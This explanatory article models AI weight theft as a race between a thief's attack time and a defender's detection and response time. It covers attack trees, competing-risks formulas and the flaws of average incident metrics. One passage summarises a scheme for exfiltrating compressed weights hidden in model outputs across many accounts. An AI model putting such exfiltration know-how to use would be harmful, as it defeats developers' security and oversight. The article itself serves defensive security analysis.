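# Attack Time Against Detection and Response Time in Models of AI Weight Theft

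## What the race between a thief and a defender consists of

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and without paying to train it, which reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4. According to RAND (2024), a US research institute, the only other things a thief needs are computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which he might infer from the weights. RAND has also defined five security levels for protecting weights. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times story in which security reviews put both companies at or just below the third level. A developer at that level can keep out criminals but can't reliably keep out skilled hackers who work for a government.

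Weights are also large, running to terabytes for leading models, and a developer can keep them in one guarded place. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, contrast them with the know-how behind AI progress, which can leak in a conversation. Copying terabytes over a network takes time, during which the developer may notice. So it makes sense to model a theft as a race, in which the thief tries to finish before the developer finds him and shuts him out.

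A typical theft over a network has four stages. The thief gets in, say by tricking an employee into running a program. The employee's account can't read the weights, so he gains more privileges, for example by stealing an administrator's password. With those he reaches a server that holds the weights, and then he sends the file out. Two clocks run in the meantime, one for the thief's progress through the stages and one for the defender's progress towards stopping him. Four quantities describe them:

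- Attack time, A, runs from the thief's first detectable action to the end of the last stage.
- Detection time, D, runs from that same action to the moment the defender recognises the intrusion.
- Response time, R, runs from recognition to the moment the thief can make no further progress.
- Containment time, C, is D + R.

The theft succeeds if the attack time A is less than the detection time D plus the response time R. Suppose the thief needs one hour to get in, five to gain privileges, two to reach the weights and twelve to send them out, so A is 20 hours. If the defender notices after 14 hours and needs four more to cut the connection, D + R is 18 hours, and the theft fails with two hours of sending left. If the response takes seven hours instead, D + R is 21 hours and the theft succeeds, although the defender knew about it six hours before the thief finished. If the defender never notices,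 D is infinite and the thief can take as long as he likes.

Detection alone does not stop an attack. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) illustrates this with a hijacking. In February 2014, the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight took over the plane and told ground control he had done so, which shortened the detection time. The Swiss Air Force still sent no escort, because it did not operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays and the plane landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m.

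Security teams usually report D and R as averages, the mean time to detect (MTTD) and the mean time to respond (MTTR). *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) uses these two as its key indicators of how quickly a team handles incidents. Different teams end the MTTR measurement at different events. In *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025), the R stands for "recovery", and the interval ends when the system has recovered, which may be long after the intruder lost access. In *From Hype to ROI* (2026), it ends when the monitoring team hands the case to the incident responders, possibly before anyone has acted on the intruder's connection. A reported MTTR of one hour could therefore be longer or shorter than R as defined here. The closest match to C is the "mean time to contain" in TechTarget's *10 important incident response metrics and how to use them*, which runs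 until an active attack can do no further harm.

### When the clocks start

Both clocks start at the first action that the defender could in principle detect. Nothing the thief does before that counts toward A. He may spend eight months on his own machines looking for a flaw in server software and writing a program to exploit it. MITRE's *Develop Capabilities* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, notes that much of this work happens where the target organisation can't see it, and suggests that defenders look for related stages of the attack instead. If the finished program takes one minute to get the thief in, entry adds only that minute to A.

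A step can therefore be very hard and still give the defender almost no time. Hard steps reduce the number of attempts, because fewer people can carry them out, but this doesn't change the race itself. Faster preparation doesn't change it either. MITRE now mentions in its entry that attackers may use AI to develop their tools. If AI cuts the eight months of preparation to one, more thieves can try, but A stays the same for each of them unless AI also speeds up the stages inside the target's network.

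### From guards and alarms to Schwartau's rule

The US military handbook *Design Guidelines for Physical Security of Facilities* (MIL-HDBK-1013/1A, 1993) had already made this point about buildings. It describes a "time race" that begins when an intruder triggers a sensor. The intruder has to get through the remaining walls and doors while someone judges whether the alarm is real and guards get to the right place. A barrier in front of the first sensor doesn't help the guards, because an undetected intruder can eventually get through any barrier.

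*MIL-HDBK-1013/1A* starts its timeline at the first point of detection, so a fence counts only if it has a sensor. The designer then adds up the time an intruder needs to break through each barrier and move between them, and the total should match the guards' response time. In the handbook's worked example, which has an alarm on the perimeter fence, the guards have about two minutes to catch the intruder before he enters the building and about six before he reaches the sensitive material. The Department of Defense's *Design to Resist Forced Entry* (2020) has replaced the handbook, but engineers still reason this way. This reasoning leads to the idea of a critical detection point, the last place on the intruder's path where an alarm leaves enough time to respond.

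In this picture the sensor goes off at once, but an intruder in a computer network may trigger nothing for days, so detection time needs its own term. Security writer Winn Schwartau's "time-based security" includes one. He published the idea as *Time-based security explained* (1998) and then as a book. Schwartau recalled in Times Higher Education that he worked it out with Bob Ayers, formerly of the US Defense Information Systems Agency.

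His complaint was that nobody could measure how strong a network's defences were. Banks can rate a vault by how long a given torch needs to burn through its wall, but a firewall has no such rating. Time could serve as the common measure, and his rule for a secure system is

P > D + R

where P is protection time, D is detection time and R is reaction time. Farhang and Grossklags define protection time as the time an attacker needs to carry out the attack, which makes P the same thing as A. Schwartau's rule is then the success condition from above, turned round to give the defender's side.

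Schwartau's standard example is a jewellery store. Robbers smash the window, which doesn't delay them, so P = 0. The sensors detect the crash within a second, so D = 1 second. The alarm takes 20 seconds to dial the police, who take 20 seconds to assess the call, another 20 to send a car, and one to four minutes to arrive. The robbers plan for the fastest response, so R = 120 seconds. The store fails the test because P is less than D + R, which is 121 seconds. Schwartau calls this total the exposure time. The owner can then estimate how much a robber could carry off in two minutes, and an insurer can use that estimate.

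Schwartau advised people to set P, the time that protection withstands an attack, to zero for computer networks because they had no measurement of it. In his network example, an intrusion detection system notices the attack in 10 seconds. Notifying someone takes two minutes, that person needs five minutes to get somewhere he can act, and the fix takes two more, so the network is exposed for 9 minutes and 10 seconds. These times are optimistic. Schwartau mentions cases where notification alone took 64 hours, the length of a weekend from Friday at 5 p.m. to Monday at 9 a.m.

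Setting P to zero is too pessimistic for weights, though, because the file is large enough to give the defender some time even if every other protection fails at once. A robber who leaves with half the jewels has half the loot, but Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that part of a model is worth far less to a thief than the whole. Their example is a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, or 3.6 terabytes. Sending that file over a connection of 10 gigabits per second would take 48 minutes, so less than a fifth of it would get out in Schwartau's 9 minutes and 10 seconds.

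The time a theft takes depends partly on the thief. Brown and colleagues consider one who is already on the server and has to hide the weights in the model's ordinary answers, which he collects through as many as 200,000 accounts. If each account receives ten pages of text and one image a day, and a tenth of that output can carry hidden data, their formula gives about 118 days for the full weights. If he first compresses the weights to a thirty-second of their size, it gives less than four days. Compression that strong makes the model worse, and the thief has to retrain it afterwards to recover some of the lost quality. In their tests at close to that level, a model of 1.5 billion parameters fell from 56.5% to 48.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%. The tests covered only small models, but Brown and colleagues found signs that larger ones compress better, which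 would make the four-day figure more plausible.

### When the times are uncertain

Schwartau's rule takes three fixed numbers and gives a yes or a no, but in the jewellery store example R varies. The police car takes between one and four minutes, so R can be anything from two minutes to five. A robber who stays for three minutes will get away on some nights and meet the police on others, and the rule's prediction depends on which value of R we use. It would be more useful to know how often he gets away.

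When times are random, the side with the shorter average time can still lose. Suppose a driver parks for 30 minutes without paying, and each minute there is a 2% chance that a traffic warden comes, if none has come yet. This 2% per minute is a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. The average wait for a warden is 50 minutes, so if the wait were always exactly that long, the driver would always escape. With random waits, he escapes only if 30 minutes in a row pass without a warden, which has a probability of 0.98 to the 30th power, or about 55%, so he gets a ticket about 45% of the time.

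A hazard rate can change over time. If the warden walks a fixed round once an hour, the hazard is close to zero just after a visit and climbs as the next one comes due. The hazard of the driver returning also changes, because a haircut almost never ends in the first five minutes but may end at any moment after half an hour. For weight theft, Brown and colleagues assume a constant detection hazard of 0.1% per day. They call the figure highly situational and acknowledge that it leaves out an important effect: a thief who does more per day may be easier to notice. A thief can often choose between being fast and being quiet, so A and D are not independent.

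Statisticians have a name for situations in which several possible events race and the first to happen decides the outcome: competing risks. Much of the theory comes from medicine, where a patient may, for example, go into hospital or die before that can happen. *Estimating disease incidence rates and transition probabilities in elderly patients* describes the set-up. Researchers follow everyone from a common starting point until the first of the events, and that event rules out observing the others. If T is the time of the first event, then each type of event j has its own hazard λⱼ(t), which *The Challenge of Time‐to‐Event Analysis for Multiple Events* defines by

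λⱼ(t) dt = P(t ≤ T < t + dt, and the event is of type j | T ≥ t)

The right-hand side is the probability that event j ends the race in the next instant, given that the race is still going at time t. Adding the hazards of all the event types gives the hazard of the race ending by any event.

In a weight theft, the race starts at the thief's first detectable action and ends when the thief finishes, at time A, or the defender contains him, at time C, whichever comes first. The theft probability is the chance that A is less than C. The defender's event has to be containment rather than detection, because a thief who has been detected can still finish while the defender is responding. Brown and colleagues end their race at detection, which amounts to setting the response time R to zero and understates the theft probability.

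### Attack trees

So far the thief has had one way through each stage, but real thieves have many. The RAND study identifies 38 distinct ways to attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. Security researchers organise such options in an attack tree, a diagram that *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explains using the example of a safe. The root is the attacker's goal, opening the safe. Below it are the ways to do this, such as picking the lock, cutting the safe open or learning the combination, and each can branch again until it reaches single actions, the leaves. At an OR node any one branch is enough, while at an AND node the attacker needs all of them. To overhear the combination, for example, he must listen in and get the owner to say it. The analyst assigns a value to each leaf and works upwards.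 If the values are costs, an OR node takes the value of its cheapest branch and an AND node takes the sum of its branches.

The same method works for time, and *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) lists the minimal time of a successful attack among the typical measures. Order now matters, because an attacker can take some steps in parallel but must take others in sequence. Researchers represent steps that must follow one another with a sequential AND node, which adds up their times. The four stages of a weight theft form such a node. Suppose the thief can enter through a software flaw in one hour or through a deceptive email in three. The OR node for entry then takes the smaller value, one hour, and if the other stages take five, two and twelve hours, the tree gives the 20 hours of the earlier example. The quickest route is not necessarily the best one for the thief. In *Towards Efficient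 Attack Tree Generation from Attack Graphs for Unobservable Target Analysis* (2026), leaves can also represent points at which the defender may detect the attacker. If exploiting the flaw sets off an alarm and the email doesn't, the thief may do better to use the email, even though it takes two hours longer.

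## Theory: the probability that the thief finishes first

An attack tree with a fixed time at each leaf gives a fixed total, such as the 20 hours for the four-stage theft. Getting a theft probability from the same stages requires both their durations and the containment time to be random. The easiest case to solve is when every hazard rate is constant, as in the traffic warden example.

If an event has a constant hazard of μ per unit of time, the probability that it hasn't happened by time t is e^(−μt), where e is about 2.718. The wait follows an exponential distribution and averages 1/μ. For the warden, μ is 0.02 per minute and t is 30 minutes, so the probability is e^(−0.6), or 55%, as before.

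### One stage, then several

Take a theft with a single stage that lasts m hours on average, against a defender who needs 1/μ hours on average to contain it. While the race is on, the thief's hazard of finishing is 1/m per hour and the defender's hazard of containing him is μ per hour. Neither rate changes, so at whatever moment the race ends, the odds that the thief ended it are 1/m to μ. His probability of winning is therefore

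(1/m) / (1/m + μ) = 1 / (1 + μm)

If the stage takes 6 hours on average and containment takes 24, the thief's odds of finishing first are 1/6 to 1/24, or four to one, which is a probability of 80%. *A secretary for Messrs. Luce and Mallows* (2026), a mathematics paper, proves the same result. For each time t, it multiplies the probability density of one event happening at t by the probability that the other hasn't happened yet, and integrates the product over all t.

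With more stages, the thief has to win one race after another. Suppose the first stage took him ten hours. The defender has also had ten hours, so it seems that containment should now be closer. With a constant hazard it isn't, because

P(C > s + t | C > s) = e^(−μ(s+t)) / e^(−μs) = e^(−μt)

After s hours without containment, the remaining wait has the same distribution as the whole wait had at the start, a property called memorylessness. *Dynamic Facility Location via Exponential Clocks* (2014) describes it using clocks that ring at random. When the first one rings, the remaining waits for the others still have their original rates. A thief who reaches the second stage therefore finishes it before containment with probability 1/(1 + μm₂), however long the first stage took. This would not hold if containment always took exactly 24 hours. A thief who spent ten hours on entry would have 14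 left, while one who spent two would have 22, so the odds in the second stage would depend on the first.

Because each race starts afresh, the probabilities multiply. For n stages with mean durations m₁ to mₙ,

P(theft) = 1/(1 + μm₁) × 1/(1 + μm₂) × … × 1/(1 + μmₙ)

Suppose each of the four stages of a weight theft takes 6 hours on average, and containment takes 24. Each stage contributes a factor of 1/(1 + 6/24), or 0.8, so the probability of theft is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41.

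The four stages take 24 hours on average, the same as the mean containment time, but the thief wins less than half the time because exponential times are skewed. Half of all containments come within 16.6 hours, and a few that take several days raise the mean to 24. The sum of four stages varies less, and the thief needs more than 22 hours about half the time.

The formula also covers a defender who doesn't watch continuously. In one game in *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025), the defender inspects at random intervals, and the attacker has to finish all his steps before the next inspection, which comes after an exponentially distributed time. If the intervals between inspections are exponential, he gains nothing by starting just after one, since the expected wait for the next is always the same.

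Biologists use the same product to model T cells, a type of immune cell. In the kinetic proofreading model, a receptor on the cell has to complete several steps while a molecule stays bound to it, and it returns to the start if the molecule comes off. *Light-based tuning of ligand half-life supports kinetic proofreading model* gives the chance of completing each step as the step's rate divided by the sum of that rate and the unbinding rate. This is the thief's factor, with unbinding in place of containment. Several slow steps in a row magnify small differences in binding time. For the same reason, halving the mean containment time in the example cuts the theft probability by more than half, to 20%.

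### Attack times of any shape

The thief's stages don't need to be exponential. If a particular theft takes exactly t hours, it succeeds when containment takes longer than t, which has probability e^(−μt). Averaging over all the values that the attack time A can take gives

P(theft) = E[e^(−μA)]

where E stands for the average. Mathematicians know the right-hand side as the Laplace transform of A, and many textbooks introduce it only as a tool for solving equations. Prabhu and Hlynka (2021), in *Laplace Transforms of Improper Random Variables*, prove that it equals the probability that A ends before an independent exponential "catastrophe", an interpretation they trace to the mathematician van Dantzig. In a weight theft, the catastrophe is containment.

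The Laplace transform of a sum of independent times is the product of their transforms, a standard rule that *Analysis of structured Markov processes* (2017) also uses. An exponential stage with mean m has the transform 1/(1 + μm), so the product formula is the special case in which every stage is exponential. A stage with another distribution contributes its own transform as a factor instead. Sending out the weights is an obvious candidate for a different distribution, because file size and connection speed largely fix how long it takes. If the last stage of the example always takes exactly 6 hours, its factor is e^(−0.25), or 0.78, instead of 0.8, and the theft probability falls from 41% to 40%.

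Regularity always hurts the thief when the defender's hazard is constant. Compare a thief who always takes 24 hours with one who takes either 12 or 36, with equal chances. The regular thief succeeds with probability e^(−1), which is 0.37. The other succeeds with probability 0.61 on his fast days and 0.22 on his slow ones, or 0.41 on average. Being 12 hours early helps him more than being 12 hours late harms him, because the curve e^(−μt) falls steeply at first and then flattens out. For any curve that bends this way, Jensen's inequality states that the average of the curve is at least as high as the curve at the average:

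E[e^(−μA)] ≥ e^(−μE[A])

For a mean attack time of 24 hours, the lowest possible theft probability is 0.37. A single exponential stage of 24 hours gives 0.50, four exponential stages of 6 hours give 0.41, and ten of 2.4 hours give 0.39, close to the limit.

The theft probability has no similar upper limit, and it can exceed 0.50. For example, a thief who finds a shortcut nine times out of ten and finishes in 2 hours, but otherwise needs 222 hours, also has a mean attack time of 24 hours, and he succeeds 83% of the time. A test that reports only a mean attack time of 24 hours is therefore compatible with any theft probability from 37% to nearly 100%.

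A thief may also never finish. *Time Dependent Analysis with Dynamic Counter Measure Trees* (2015) notes that, with the usual distributions, an attacker who has enough time always succeeds. The Laplace form doesn't need this assumption. *Clearing Analysis on Phases* (2015) allows a time to be infinite with some probability, and such cases add nothing to the average because e^(−μt) shrinks to zero as t grows. If 30% of thieves never find a way to the weights and the rest follow the four-stage example, the theft probability is 0.7 × 0.41, or 29%. Without a defender it would be 70%.

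### Detection rates that differ by stage

Developers don't watch every part of a network equally closely. The stage probabilities can still be multiplied if the defender's rate is constant within each stage, so stage i can have its own rate μᵢ and a factor of 1/(1 + μᵢmᵢ). Suppose the developer watches the server with the weights so closely that containment takes an average of 6 hours there, compared with 24 hours elsewhere. The factor for that stage drops from 0.8 to 0.5, and the theft probability drops from 41% to 26%. This calculation requires the response to take effect as soon as the thief is detected. Otherwise, a response that began in one stage might take effect in the next, and the rate would depend on what happened earlier in the attack.

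The rate may also rise as the theft goes on, because a thief leaves traces. *Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019) distinguishes attackers who cover their tracks from those who can still be discovered through each defence they have broken. In the running example, suppose the rate is 1/24 per hour in the first stage and rises by another 1/24 with each later stage, because the defender can still find the earlier traces. The four factors are then 0.80, 0.67, 0.57 and 0.50, and the theft probability is 15% instead of 41%. If the thief can lie completely still between stages, the rate is zero during the pause, and the factor for the pause is 1 however long it lasts.

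*Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data* (Outkin, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) uses a version with one-hour steps. The attack begins with a deceptive email and ends when the attacker has found the remote terminal units of a power grid, which he can then manipulate. In each hour he advances, gets caught or stays where he is. An hour in which he stays where he is doesn't change his odds, so his chance of completing a stage is the hourly probability of advancing divided by the hourly probability of either advancing or getting caught. The hardest stage is getting malicious code to run on an employee's computer. Each hour he has a 22% chance of succeeding and a 65% chance of getting caught, so he completes this stage 25% of the time.

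Multiplying the factors for all the stages gives 3.9%, and Outkin and colleagues put the chance of success without detection at about 4%. They took the hourly probabilities from published research and expert opinion and describe them as rough approximations. The 4% is a useful check on the arithmetic, but it does not measure how often such attacks succeed.

### Alarms that a step sets off

Some alarms don't depend on how long the thief takes. Logging in with an administrator's stolen password from an unfamiliar machine may trigger an alert whether the thief spent a minute or a week preparing. Let dᵢ be the probability that carrying out stage i sets off such a step alarm, and assume again that the response is immediate. The thief then gets through the stage with probability 1 − dᵢ.

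Lohn makes a similar distinction between two strategies, blockade and delay. In a blockade, each defence fails to stop the attacker with probability p, so he gets past n independent defences with probability pⁿ. In a delay strategy, the defender expects the attacker to break every defence eventually and hopes to find him first. If each defence holds him up for a fixed time τ and the defender discovers him at rate λ, he gets through all n undiscovered with probability e^(−λτn). A password can be used in either strategy. Its strength depends on how likely the attacker is to guess it in a blockade, and on how long guessing takes in a delay strategy. A step alarm with an immediate response works like a blockade.

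A step alarm with a 20% chance of going off gives the same factor as a 6-hour stage in the running example, 0.8. Four of them also lead to a theft probability of 41%, so a record of how many thefts succeeded couldn't tell us which kind of detection the developer has. The difference appears when the stages change:

| | Detection depends on time | Step alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Four stages of 6 hours | 41% | 41% |
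| Each stage takes 12 hours | 20% | 41% |
| Each stage takes 3 hours | 62% | 41% |
| A fifth stage of the same kind | 33% | 33% |

If only step alarms can catch the thief, his probability of finishing first stays the same whether a stage is made slower or he works twice as fast. Adding a stage helps the defender in both cases, but only if the thief can't avoid it. If he can get around it by a route without an alarm, its factor is 1 and the probability doesn't change.

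Outkin and colleagues also used test data to estimate the probability of an alarm at each step. MITRE had imitated the methods of a hacking group, APT3, against security products from twelve companies, and the estimate for each step was the share of companies whose products detected it. For the most capable defender, in one variant of the attack, the probabilities at the five steps with alarms before the goal were 75%, 50%, 17%, 8% and 42%. Multiplying the chances of escaping each alarm gives the attacker just under a 6% chance of reaching the goal. In the other variant, the probabilities were 58%, 8%, 17%, 17% and 25%, which gives the attacker a 20% chance. These figures assume that every detection ends the attack, so a defender who is slow to act on alerts would do worse.

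A stage can have both kinds of detection. If the alarm doesn't depend on how long the stage takes, the thief has to escape both, and the combined formula is

P(theft) = product over all stages of (1 − dᵢ) / (1 + μᵢmᵢ)

If each of the four stages in the running example also has a 10% chance of setting off a step alarm, the thief's chance of finishing first falls from 41% to 0.41 × 0.9⁴, or 27%. Once the response takes time, his chance also depends on where on the path the alarm goes off. Suppose it goes off just as the last stage begins, and the response and the last stage each take an exponentially distributed time with a mean of 6 hours. If nothing else can stop the thief, he still gets away half the time.

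### What the formulas assume

The calculation assumes that the stages are independent. This fails if some thieves are faster than others at every stage, because a fast first stage then suggests that the later ones will be fast too. Suppose half of the thieves need 2 hours per stage on average and half need 10. The mean is still 6 hours, but the faster half succeed 73% of the time and the slower half 25%, which makes 49% overall instead of 41%. Step alarms are also not independent if they share a weakness, because a method that hides the thief from one may hide him from the next. Lohn handles this with a dependence factor f, which multiplies the thief's chance of getting past each defence after the first. With f = 1.1, four step alarms that would each catch him 20% of the time on their own leave him a 55% chance of getting past them all. The thief's attack time must also be independent of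 the defender's detection and response time, which rules out a thief who works slowly to avoid detection.

Assuming constant rates can change the result more than one might expect. In *Survivability Analysis of a Computer System under an Advanced Persistent Threat Attack*, Rodríguez, Chang and colleagues model a race that starts when someone announces a software flaw. On average, the attacker needs 4 days to write a program that exploits the flaw, 7 to get it into the system, 1 to make it permanent, 7 to find sensitive data and 2 to send the data out, or 21 days in total. The defender needs 20 days on average to prepare a patch. Rodríguez and colleagues make all the times exponential and acknowledge that this is a simplification. Their model also allows for crashes, but without those, the product formula gives the attacker a 40% chance of finishing before the patch is ready. If every time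 were exactly equal to its mean, the attacker would always finish one day after the patch was ready.

*First passage events in biological systems with non-exponential inter-event times* similarly warns that exponential waiting times might be a poor approximation for multi-step races in cells and epidemics. The Laplace form solves this problem on the thief's side but not on the defender's, where a constant rate is doubtful because containment consists of detection followed by a response. In an example from *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), an attack takes 50 seconds on average to do harm and detection takes 10. The defender prevents 83% of attacks if the response is immediate, but only 46% if it takes a fixed 30 seconds.

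The formulas also assume that the thief only moves forwards. Suppose that one time in four, when he reaches the server, he finds that someone has changed the administrator's password, and he has to go back and gain his privileges again. In the running example, this lowers his chance from 41% to 37%. Pushing him back without removing him therefore helps the defender, but much less than containing him does. The formulas don't let him retreat by choice either. A thief who notices an investigation and leaves before anyone shuts him out hasn't finished, but he keeps his method and can use it again later.

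### Repeated attempts

Everything so far concerns one attempt. If a thief can start again after each failure, and every attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each independent attempt has a 41% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65% for two attempts, 79% for three and 93% for five. At the 4% chance in the power grid example, it reaches 50% after 17 attempts. In Outkin and colleagues' model, the attacker starts over whenever the defender catches him, and he usually succeeds eventually. In one simulated run he reached his goal within 200 hours.

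The same formula applies if the attempts come from different thieves. Lohn is somewhat reassured that the number of defences a developer needs grows more slowly than the number of attackers. The increase can still be large. As long as the overall risk is small, ten times as many thieves means that each one's chance of success has to fall to a tenth to keep that risk the same. This takes three or four more stages if each stage stops half of the thieves who reach it, and about ten more if each stops only a fifth, as in the running example.

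Models often assume that attempts are independent. *Reasoning about Moving Target Defense in Attack Modeling Formalisms* (2022), for instance, gives each repetition of an attack step the same chance of success, whatever happened before. But a failure often changes the probability that the next attempt succeeds. Suppose half of all thieves have a method that works 82% of the time against a certain developer, and the other half have one that never works. The average across thieves is still 41%, but the probability that a given thief succeeds within five attempts is 50%, rather than the 93% that independence would imply, and more attempts hardly raise it.

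*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* proves the general version for defenders who repeatedly examine a system, rather than for thieves. If the success probability Θ varies from case to case, the chance of at least one success in n trials is 1 − E[(1 − Θ)ⁿ], which by Jensen's inequality is never higher than the chance calculated from the average Θ. It also shows that no finite number of trials can separate a method that never works from one that works very rarely, so a developer who has seen a hundred failures can't conclude that the method is harmless.

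The defender can learn from failed attempts too. In *Toward a Theory of Cyber Attacks*, Valizadeh and van Dijk (2019) make the chance of blocking the attacker's next move depend on how many of his moves the defender has already captured. A blocked move delays the attacker but doesn't undo his progress. If the chance of blocking levels off below 100%, a persistent attacker almost surely wins. Suppose the defender never blocks more than 90% of moves, and half of the unblocked ones succeed. Their bound then gives an attacker who needs four successes at least a 97% chance of getting them within 400 moves.

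To stop the attacker, the defender's chance of missing a move has to fall quickly as the defender captures more moves. Valizadeh and van Dijk prove that it can be enough for this chance to fall with the square of the number of captured moves. The attacker then has a negligible chance of reaching a distant goal, although he still makes progress that grows with the logarithm of the time he has. This result is more reassuring against a worm that has to infect thousands of computers than against a thief who has to complete only four stages.

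How fast the defender learns also matters in the running example. If the thief's 41% chance is divided by the attempt number, it falls to 20% on the second attempt and 14% on the third. He still has a 90% chance of succeeding within a hundred attempts, and he is certain to succeed eventually. If it is divided by the square of the attempt number, it falls to 10% and then 5%, and his chance of ever succeeding is only 55%. A thief who switches to a method the defender hasn't seen may be able to start again at 41%.

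## Theory: why averages of detection and response times are not enough

The running example's theft probability of 41% assumes that the defender contains the thief at a constant rate. To see how much the result depends on that assumption, we can keep the four exponential 6-hour stages and the mean containment time of 24 hours, and change only the shape of the containment-time distribution.

### Three defenders with the same average

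A more realistic defender might need an average of 12 hours for detection and another 12 for response, with both times exponentially distributed. The thief finishes stages at a rate of 1/6 per hour, and the defender finishes his current step at a rate of 1/12 per hour. The thief therefore has a 2/3 chance of finishing his current stage before the defender finishes his current step. The thief wins if he finishes four stages before the defender finishes both steps.

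He gets through all four before detection with probability (2/3)⁴, or 20%. He can also win after detection, which may come during any of the four stages. Each of these cases has a probability of 1/3 × (2/3)⁴, and together they add 26%:

P(theft) = (2/3)⁴ + 4 × (1/3) × (2/3)⁴ = 0.46

In more than half of these successful thefts, the defender already knew about the thief.

A third defender always takes exactly 24 hours. Stages take 6 hours on average, so the thief could complete an average of four in that time. The actual number follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of events that happen at a constant rate. The theft fails if the thief completes three or fewer stages, which has a probability of e⁻⁴ × (1 + 4 + 4²/2 + 4³/6), or 43%, so the theft probability is 57%.

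The regular defender does worst because he never contains the theft quickly. The constant-rate defender contains it in under 6 hours in 22% of cases, while the thief finishes that early in only 2%. The constant-rate defender is also sometimes very slow, but this does little harm because the thief finishes within 48 hours in 96% of cases. A containment time of 500 hours is therefore barely worse than one of 50.

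Regularity can also help the defender. If containment took 6 hours on average, the thief would beat a regular defender 2% of the time and a constant-rate defender 6% of the time. A defender who is nearly always fast enough gains little from extra speed on some days, but loses when he is slow on others. Against this thief, the two defenders do equally well when the mean containment time is about 16 hours.

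### Fast cases and slow cases

A security team may deal with familiar malware within an hour or two but need days for a method it has never seen. Suppose it contains half of all intrusions in 2 hours on average and the other half in 46, with exponentially distributed times in each group. The overall mean is still 24 hours. By the product formula, the thief wins 0.4% of the time in the fast group and 61% in the slow group, or 31% overall.

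| Containment time (mean 24 hours) | Under 6 hours | Theft probability |
|---|---|---|
| Always exactly 24 hours | 0% | 57% |
| Detection and response, 12 hours each | 9% | 46% |
| Exponential | 22% | 41% |
| Half fast (2 hours), half slow (46 hours) | 54% | 31% |

Nearly all the remaining thefts come from the slow group. If the team cuts the slow mean from 46 hours to 22, the theft probability falls from 30.8% to 19%. If it cuts the fast mean from 2 hours to zero, the probability falls only to 30.6%. The slow group has more hours to cut, but taking two hours off the slow mean still lowers the probability to 30.2%, about three times the reduction from taking two hours off the fast mean, even though both cuts change the overall average equally.

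A team whose target is an average has no reason to prioritize its slow cases, and the fast ones are probably easier to improve. It can even meet the target without improving anything. If it starts to count one harmless case, closed at once, for every real intrusion, its average halves and the probability of theft stays the same. Ranking teams by their averages can also put them in the wrong order. A team that contains half of all intrusions in 2 hours and half in 94 has a mean of 48 hours, yet thieves finish before containment 39% of the time, slightly less often than they do against the constant-rate team with a mean of 24 hours.

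If a theft takes exactly a hours, it succeeds with probability P(C > a), the share of intrusions that the team fails to contain within a hours. This share seems a better target than average detection and response times. A team could estimate how long the quickest plausible theft would take and track the share of intrusions it contains in less time than that.

Averages are also noisy. In the fast-and-slow example, containment times have a standard deviation of 39 hours, so an average over 20 incidents has a standard error of about 9 hours. The team could get faster at containing incidents and still see its average rise by chance. *Incident Metrics in SRE*, Davidovič's Google report on service outages, uses simulation and statistical analysis to show that mean recovery times are "poorly suited for decision making or trend analysis".

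A different problem arises if the defender finds intruders only by searching the network from time to time. Suppose nine out of ten gaps between searches last 8 hours and the tenth lasts a week, or 168 hours. The average gap is 24 hours, but the long gaps take up 70% of all the time, so a thief who arrives at a random moment will probably land in one. On average he has 60 hours until the next search. Brooker (2026) describes the same effect, known as the inspection paradox, for people who use an online service during an outage. If X is the length of a gap, the mean wait is

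E[X²] / (2E[X]) = ½ (E[X] + Var(X)/E[X])

where Var(X) is the variance. With perfectly regular gaps the variance is zero, and the thief would have only 12 hours on average.

### Intrusions that nobody detects

Up to this point the defender has always noticed the thief eventually. Let q be the share of intrusions that he never detects. A thief in this group has unlimited time, so he succeeds if he is capable of finishing at all. If p is the theft probability for the other intrusions, then

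P(theft) = q + (1 − q) × p

If the defender misses 20% of intrusions (q) and 41% of the detected ones still end in theft (p), the overall theft probability is 53%. Halving the mean containment time for detected intrusions lowers it to 36%, compared with 20% if the defender also detected every intrusion. Even if the defender contained every detected intrusion instantly, the theft probability would still be 20% with q at 20%, because the defender can't respond to intrusions that go undetected.

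The mean detection time over all intrusions is infinite whenever q is above zero. Teams report a finite MTTD because they can only average over the intrusions they have found. Two developers could both report an MTTD of 10 hours even if one detects every intrusion and the other misses half.

Public records also leave out undetected intrusions. In *A Novel Model of Cyber Combat*, Spey and Rogozinski (2024) compared a simulation with the VERIS Community Database, a voluntary collection of security incidents. They note that intruders are unlikely to report their own successes, but treat this bias as minor because they only want to know how long detected intrusions last. Anyone who uses such data to calculate the probability of theft can't ignore the bias, because the thief is sure to succeed in the missing cases.

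Better detection can make the MTTD look worse. Suppose a developer suffers 100 intrusions and detects 80 of them, after 24 hours on average. A new tool then detects 10 of the other 20, after 150 hours on average. The share of intrusions that go undetected falls from 20% to 10%, but the MTTD rises from 24 hours to 38.

### Thieves who are both quick and quiet

Skilled thieves may work faster than others and also be harder to notice, a connection that separate averages for A and C hide.

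In the product formula, each stage's factor depends only on μm, the mean length of the stage divided by the mean containment time. This ratio is 0.25 in the running example. Suppose instead that it is 0.05 for the more skilled half of attackers and 0.45 for the rest. The skilled half might need 3 hours per stage against a containment time of 60 hours, and the others 9 hours against 20. The average ratio is still 0.25, but the skilled attackers succeed 82% of the time and the others 23%. The overall theft probability is therefore 52%, compared with 41% when every attacker has a ratio of 0.25.

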